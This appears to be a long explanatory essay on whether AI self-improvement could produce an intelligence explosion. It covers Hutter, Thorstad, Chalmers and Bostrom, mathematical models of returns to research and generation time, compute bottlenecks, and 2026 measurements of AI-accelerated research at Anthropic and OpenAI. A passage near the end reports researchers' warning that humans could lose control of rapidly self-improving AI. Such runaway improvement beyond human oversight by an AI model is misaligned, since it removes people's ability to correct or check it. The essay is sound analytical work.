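### What a rise in speed would look like

The fallback relies heavily on speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asks who would notice if only speed increased. He imagines a society of minds living inside a computer. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants cannot tell, because their days feel as long as before. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and if the acceleration is steep enough, an endless future for them fits into a finite stretch of outside time.

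People outside an intelligence explosion could at first record it and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually their equipment would be too slow even to record it. An efficient society would also compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter thinks outsiders would eventually see only a curious physical process, with no sign of intelligence. That assumes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter, and the people outside lose the competition for it.

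Hutter therefore wondered in what sense intelligence would have exploded at all, since insiders might not notice the acceleration and outsiders might not understand anything that happened. Chalmers replied that the acceleration would probably be uneven, so insiders could compare themselves with slower processes, and that better algorithms would produce a noticeable difference in kind.

Unevenness also limits the benefits of speed. Hutter points out that a mind that speeds up while its environment doesn't has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience a one-day experiment as a wait of nearly three years. They would plan the experiment very well, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from little data.

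Hutter raises a deeper difficulty, which is that intelligence may have a maximum, in which case it can't become infinite. In tic-tac-toe, for example, perfect play is easy to learn, and more computing power wouldn't improve a player who had learned it. He and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a score between zero and one, with simpler environments counting for more. An ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it.

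Whether intelligence has a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a chess program's score I rises steadily from zero to the maximum of one over a year. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same progress reaches 2 halfway through the year, 10 after nine-tenths of it and 1,000 after 99.9%, and grows without limit as the year ends. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, but he isn't sure about the real world, where a tiny advantage near the top might decide who survives. He doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, though he can't rule it out. A ceiling would rule out infinite intelligence, but Chalmers's conclusion requires only that the ceiling be at least roughly as far above us as we are above mice.

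### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks this is so unlikely at the outset that it needs very strong evidence.

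Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. That year is almost over, and the prediction has failed. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI research to slow because ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as at the start. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder for anyone to catch, so he argues that using artificial researchers would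 not remove the problem.

This is his most important objection, but it leaves out growth in research effort. If the next improvement is ten times harder to find but research effort has grown twentyfold, it arrives in half the time. Human researchers don't multiply when they invent a better chip, but AI researchers might, because a more efficient program lets the same computers run more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which progress accelerates only if the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Thorstad knows that such models exist and already include diminishing returns. Neither his examples nor Chalmers's Turing example can show which effect is larger.

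Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Still, a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into a year, so bottlenecks are a much stronger argument against unlimited growth than against a short, very rapid burst.

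He makes a related point about physics. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and chips overheat if too much power runs through them. These are real limits on today's way of making chips, but they do not show that human-level intelligence is anywhere near the most that matter can support.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become some 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds hard to believe. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

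But whether improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favor. A lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad asks defenders of the singularity to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially, and this is one. It doesn't help them much, because nobody knows whether odds at chess, or anything like them, track the ability to design better machines.

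Thorstad makes similar complaints about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates the rate at which intelligence grows by dividing skilled design effort by the difficulty of further progress. He suggests that the difficulty might drop sharply just after the first brain emulation, as its makers found quick improvements, such as simplifying the model to run faster or scanning a wider range of people. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might be quick, but sees no reason to think they would continue as far as superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom also expected diminishing returns before long.

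These objections are more damaging the faster the explosion is supposed to be. Bostrom thought a rise within minutes, days or months highly likely, and Thorstad is right that such a claim needs far more evidence than anyone had offered. Chalmers allowed for one that took decades. To grow a thousandfold in fifty years, intelligence would have to grow by about 15% a year, which is fast but has precedents in technology.

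*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson 2025) defends the hypothesis partly by separating a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, while the case for it is much stronger and the objections to it are much weaker. For the strong version, it offers a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning.

When they announced the paper online, a commenter objected to the assumption that doubling the computing power doubles the number of useful AI researchers, arguing that a second copy of the same AI, unlike a second hire, brings no new training or ideas. The reply gave the example of copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and branch out, whereas a company that kept hiring new people would have to accept less and less talented ones. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be nearly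 as good as the same number of extra researchers, but thought that a company of only Avas would share all of her blind spots. Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters because the case that AI researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on how much the thousandth copy adds.

### The premises in late 2026

Progress in AI has strengthened the equivalence premise more than the others, mostly through machine learning, which Chalmers had mentioned as one possible path but did not rely on to support the premise. Leading systems now match or beat experts at much of mathematics and programming, though they still fail at much ordinary professional work. Chalmers's reluctance to expect human-level AI before 2040 looks too cautious. None of this progress came from copying a brain, so it provides little evidence about whether brain emulation is feasible.

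The extension premise also looks more plausible than it did in 2010. The method that seems most likely to reach human-level intelligence is one that developers regularly extend by changing the training or adding computing power. In chess and Go, the same general approach produced systems that play far better than the best humans. It may not go as far beyond human ability in every kind of intellectual work, particularly where it is hard to tell a brilliant answer from a good one.

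The amplification premise remains almost untested. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that no AI design has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, finds that it is still an open question whether such improvement can compound across generations. AI systems may get better at improving AI for a few generations and then stop, and a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. To test the proportionality thesis, researchers would need AI systems that are better at designing AI than the best humans. They would then have to observe these systems build several generations of successors and measure whether the improvements shrink.

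## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it slow down?

If AI systems take over designing their successors, progress speeds up only if their capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much better a mind you get by using extra computing power or a better algorithm to design it. He complained that people had written several formulas for sudden speedups in economic growth but had hardly tried to formalize Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He wanted each side of the debate to draw its return-on-investment curve so that historical evidence, such as the record of chess programs, could prove some of them wrong.

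Economists and AI researchers have since drawn many such curves. The simplest depends mainly on one number.

### The basic equation

Let C stand for all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. Let A stand for the efficiency of that software, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of computers can do with it. Both start at 1. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when C doubles once:

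A = C^r

Doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. When Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, he is in effect claiming that r is low.

While people do the research, C grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now let AI do all of it, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to A:

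dC/dt = kA = kC^r

Here k sets the starting speed. With k = 0.5 a year, the AIs begin at a pace that would add half as much research in a year as everyone had done before. To solve the equation, divide both sides by C^r and integrate. For r = 0.5 this gives 2√C = 2 + 0.5t, with t in years, and the other cases work the same way:

- **r = 0.5:** C = (1 + 0.25t)^2 and A = 1 + 0.25t. Efficiency rises by the same amount every year. The first doubling takes four years, the next eight and the one after that sixteen.
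- **r = 1:** C and A both equal e^(0.5t). This is exponential growth, and every doubling takes about 17 months.
- **r = 2:** C = 1/(1 − 0.5t) and A is the square of that. Efficiency reaches 4 after one year, 16 after a year and a half and 400 after 1.9 years. After two years it is infinite.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the difference with an example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the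 three doublings take two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1. There, C must double each time A doubles, so the research needed goes from 1 to 2 to 4, and twice as many AIs finish twice as much research in the same time. When r is 0.5, C has to quadruple each time, so each doubling of A needs four times as much research as the last, and a workforce that has only doubled takes twice as long. When r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 71% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

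This condition does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues that the runaway begins when gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvement, not at a particular level of intelligence. Self-improvement would slow down if r were 0.5, even with brilliant AIs, and would speed up if r were 2, even with mediocre ones, provided they could do all the work.

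The equation also describes something narrower than Good had in mind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls it a "labour explosion", because the number of AI researchers grows but the researchers need not get cleverer. He sees it as something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

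### What is the value of r?

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson looked for fields where somebody had measured both. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI used the number of people publishing relevant papers as a stand-in for research effort and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AIs use data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers, which gives 4, but they don't trust that figure much.

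Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these measurements miss. Most of the AI figures count only gains in training efficiency. Including better prompting, fine-tuning and tools might double r, and including entirely new abilities might double it again, which gave a range of roughly 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more computers to experiment with every year, while in this scenario the hardware stays fixed, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes.

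The adjustments are judgment calls, and each is about as large as the gap between most of the measured values and 1. So the measurements alone don't establish whether AI research is above or below 1.

The value of r can't stay the same forever either. At the physical limit of what a set of computers can do, further research gains nothing and r is zero. Eth and Davidson think that limit is far away. A common estimate is that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs were approaching 10^26 in early 2025. If the brain estimate is roughly right, AI's learning efficiency could improve at least a hundredfold before it matches that of people.

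Later estimates are still close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gathers several and adds a new one, based mainly on the cost of running AI models. Running costs matter more here than training costs because they determine how many AI researchers a given set of computers can run.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
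| Language models, another estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree for lack of strong evidence, since existing estimates rest on flawed data and models.

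When r is close to 1, its exact value matters less than the mathematics suggests. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about eight months at r = 1.1, and in about fourteen at r = 0.9. The first process is heading for infinity and the second is slowing down, but someone living through either would struggle to tell which it was. Even at r = 0.7, where Eth and Davidson calculate that doubling times lengthen from 30 days to 41, 55, 74 and 100, efficiency rises about thirtyfold within a year. At r = 3, doubling times shrink to 19 days, then 12, then less than 8. Progress that eventually slows down can still start out very fast, and how fast depends on the starting speed k as well as on r.

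### When AI can do only part of the work

The basic equation assumes that AI does every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability* drops this assumption and separates the share of research tasks AI can perform from how much work it gets out of each computer on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only the share of tasks grows, the same amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

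To estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, the paper uses the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes a little under half of the growth to better software. Assuming that long tasks make up a steadily shrinking part of research work, it calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of what is left. This puts the returns to automation at 3.45, well above the break-even value of 1. The returns to efficiency are only slightly above break-even, at 1.07. Doubling all past research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and breaking even requires it to become twice as efficient.

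Both figures are very uncertain. The paper varied all its inputs across their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulated cases, and both conditions held in 49% of them. It warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the speed of efficiency progress, on which published sources differ by a factor of ten.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research improves the software. It multiplies how strongly each step responds to the one before. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without outside help. The paper takes the return to research as about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the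 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if one extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points between an early-2025 model and a recent one. A gain of 15% a point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the current gain.

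They also describe how a real acceleration could be short-lived. If AI can improve only one of two costly stages in training a model, the other becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Progress would be fast while the first stage had room to improve, then stall until AI could speed up the other. Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

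### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computers. If the number of AI researchers keeps doubling but the number of computers doesn't, the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

Whether the wait matters depends on how well researchers can substitute for computers. A researcher who designs one careful experiment instead of ten careless ones is using thought in place of computing. But if every idea needs a huge test run, extra researchers add little because they must wait for the same computers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies raise the amount of computing per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. Researchers and computing are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, and complements,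 each of limited use without the other, if it is below 1.

The difference becomes enormous when only one input grows. In the standard formula, with researchers and computers weighted equally, a million times as many researchers with the same computers produce about 250,000 times as much research if the elasticity is 2. If it is 0.5, they produce less than twice as much, and adding more researchers can never more than double the original output.

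Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes.

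But the models also became much larger, and a test on a small model may reveal little about a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, measuring computing by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This estimate gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

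If the higher figure is right, an explosion still depends on whether r is above 1. If the lower one is right, an explosion could happen only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have set one off on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

Their second estimate has a serious weakness. They had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, but that number is what they needed to observe. They acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong proportion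 would harm the estimate only if the true proportion changed over the decade.

Both estimates should also be treated with caution because they come from a decade in which computing per researcher rose. Automated research on fixed hardware would lower that ratio, since vast numbers of researchers would share the same computers. Nobody has seen a laboratory work like that, and the elasticity could be quite different.

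Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size, so the number of experiments keeps pace with the number of researchers. This answers the objection only if experiments can stay the same size. If a useful test has to be nearly as large as the newest model, and the newest model uses all the available hardware, the number of tests does not increase.

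They expect AI researchers to find ways around even this. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. AI researchers might also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or concentrate on methods that need little computing. These are good reasons to expect that researchers can replace some computing, but weaker reasons to expect that a million times as many researchers could keep replacing it.

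The size of the hardware may limit the value of new discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that recent advances in pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, have helped large models more than small ones, with gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no benefit until someone built large enough computers. AI researchers on fixed hardware could then produce many excellent ideas that nobody could use.

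This question was still open in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. The limited data suggest that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce an explosion. It is unclear whether experiments must grow this way, but if they must, it matters little whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

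### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of computers, training a leading AI model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that some of the gains in efficiency can go into shorter training. A thirtyfold gain might cut the next run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each is 25% shorter. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they acknowledge that r might not stay above 1 if so much of the gain went into speed.

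Those sums work only if a training run can become as short as anyone likes. Ord's analysis centers on this assumption. He uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one system to the better system it helps build. Most equations for an intelligence explosion leave out generation time and treat improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain starts contributing to the next one immediately.

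This omission can change the answer. Suppose a system's ability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A^2 a year. If the growth is continuous, its ability becomes infinite after one year. If the system instead adds A^2 to its ability at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is very fast, but ability is still finite in every year. With steps of a fixed length, no rule can make ability infinite by a given date, because only finitely many steps come before that date and each adds a finite amount.

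Ord proves that true singular growth, in which ability becomes infinite at a definite time, requires the lengths of all the rounds of self-improvement to add up to a finite total and the gains from those rounds to add up without limit. The gains can shrink from one round to the next, as long as their sum has no limit. The most important requirement is that the generation time, the length of a round, approaches zero quickly enough.

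The speed explosion, in which each generation of AI works twice as fast as the one before, meets both conditions. If the rounds take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, they add up to 24 months, when the speed becomes infinite. According to Ord, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published such a sum in 1985, long before Chalmers described it. Yudkowsky used the same series in a 1996 essay.

If no round can take less than a month, perhaps because some test or training run can't go any faster, the first four rounds are unchanged, and after 22.5 months the AI is 16 times as fast as at the start. The next round would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every round after it. Growth is then exponential, with speed doubling every month. Instead of becoming infinite at month 24, the AI's speed is 32 times the original. But this is hardly reassuring, because doubling every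 month still means a 4,096-fold increase every year.

Even if rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short, there is no singularity if they shorten too slowly. Suppose the nth round takes 12/n months, so the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The length of a round approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit, reaching about seven and a half years after a thousand rounds. If the nth round instead takes 12/n^1.01 months, infinitely many rounds fit into about a century. In practice, nobody could distinguish these two sequences for a very long time, although only the second produces a singularity. Knowing whether growth is mathematically singular would therefore help little in judging how dangerous the next few years would be.

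Even when improvement is continuous, ability can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. This happens if ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A). A quantity that is squared every year grows this way, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Ord thinks such growth could occur if A represents the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Only a narrow range of conditions produces this growth in continuous models, but it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once Ord accounts for the length of each round.

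He considers a floor very likely. Some loops in AI development take seconds, such as when a system rewrites the instructions and tools around it. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same.

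Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. At first, progress is exponential, at the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate itself rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach some ceiling, which might be the limit of intelligence itself but could equally be the limit of silicon chips or of the available training data.

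This makes an explosion hard to recognize while it is happening. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Similarly, a value of r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because the outcome depends on the returns and the generation time much later. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

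## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Only measurements can show whether self-improvement has begun to speed up, since equations just describe when it would. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had released figures from their own research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's. Some of these figures measure how much of the work AI does. Others measure how fast the models improve, which is more direct evidence of whether development is speeding up.

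### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Neither share equals the resulting speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 26 of them completely. The project now takes 74 hours, so it goes 1.35 times as fast, or less if somebody has to check the AI's work. If writing code takes half of the project's time and AI does all of it instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. The shares can also understate the effect, because AI may speed up work that a person leads.

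Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half of their time. The calculation uses the standard economic formula, in which output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, and assumes that everything else is unchanged.

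This is more than the twofold limit in the example above because the formula allows for changes in how researchers work, such as running checks they would once have skipped. If research needed code and thought in fixed proportions, researchers could not have used more than twice as much code, but Anthropic produced eight times as much.

More productive researchers do not speed up a laboratory by the same factor, because it also needs computers for experiments. Kwa converts the 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.8, using a formula that gives computing almost half the weight. He notes that the 2.8 may be too high, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same job and people may ask for code of little value. His central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

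Code volume has become a worse guide since then. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's formula would imply that researchers were 6.7 times as productive. The two baselines differ somewhat, but a rise from 2.8 to 6.7 in one quarter is hard to believe. More likely, engineers now generate a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

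People's estimates of how much AI helps them vary with the measure and can be badly wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

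In a follow-up by METR (2026), returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with late-2025 AI tools, and new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included no gain. The true gain may have been much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that benefited most probably never entered the experiment.

If AI only wrote code, deciding what to try next would soon limit progress. Anthropic tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. So AI is getting better at some research decisions too, though choosing a next step is easier than choosing a research program.

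### A warning and a doubt

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper through a University of Cambridge program on AI science and policy, warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they thought such an event could compress years of progress into months or less.

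Their evidence that the process had begun came largely from Anthropic. They cited the rise to 26% in AI-led research and a rise in AI's share of approved code from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single developer could then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

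The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, it would double five more times between the paper's publication and mid-2028, growing from one working day to 32, or a little over six weeks. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only about eight working days. The date therefore depends heavily on whether the recent pace lasts and whether skill at well-defined tasks carries over to open-ended research.

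The researchers wanted governments to prepare immediately, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." They feared that AI would change society faster than people could adapt, that humans would lose control of it, and that it would weaken checks on power. Their argument for preparing early does not depend on the mid-2028 date being right.

The same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked in a title, *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* The question was fair, because an explosion should make AI improve faster, and the share of code that AI writes is not evidence that this is happening. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The scores of publicly released models could also support Naam's doubt. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating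 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the scores could fit a single large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in the rate of progress.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Better evidence came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

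The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

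METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without that help would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Outsiders can't check this guess properly because the published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors.

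Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: this may be the same one-time gain that OpenAI had a year earlier. In 2024 OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, and its scores began to climb about twice as fast. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in several measures of AI progress to around this change. Coding agents can hardly have caused OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

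METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about 2026. A one-time change in training should leave progress at a new, steady rate, whereas if AI is causing the speedup, the rate should keep rising as the AI improves. One year of scores is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits METR's chart fairly well with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

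Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

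The answer to Naam's question has therefore changed since September. Progress at one company has sped up, and AI is probably the main reason. But doubling the pace is far less than the speedup needed to fit years of progress into months, and the strongest evidence for the doubling comes from a single laboratory.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on November 22. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To calculate the loss, researchers show the model text that it has not seen, take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

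loss = average of −log(probability of the correct next token)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and companies also call this loss log-perplexity. On code that OpenAI wrote for its own use, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

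Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure is much larger than METR's twofold one partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. After such a stall, a return to ordinary progress in pretraining would look like a huge acceleration.

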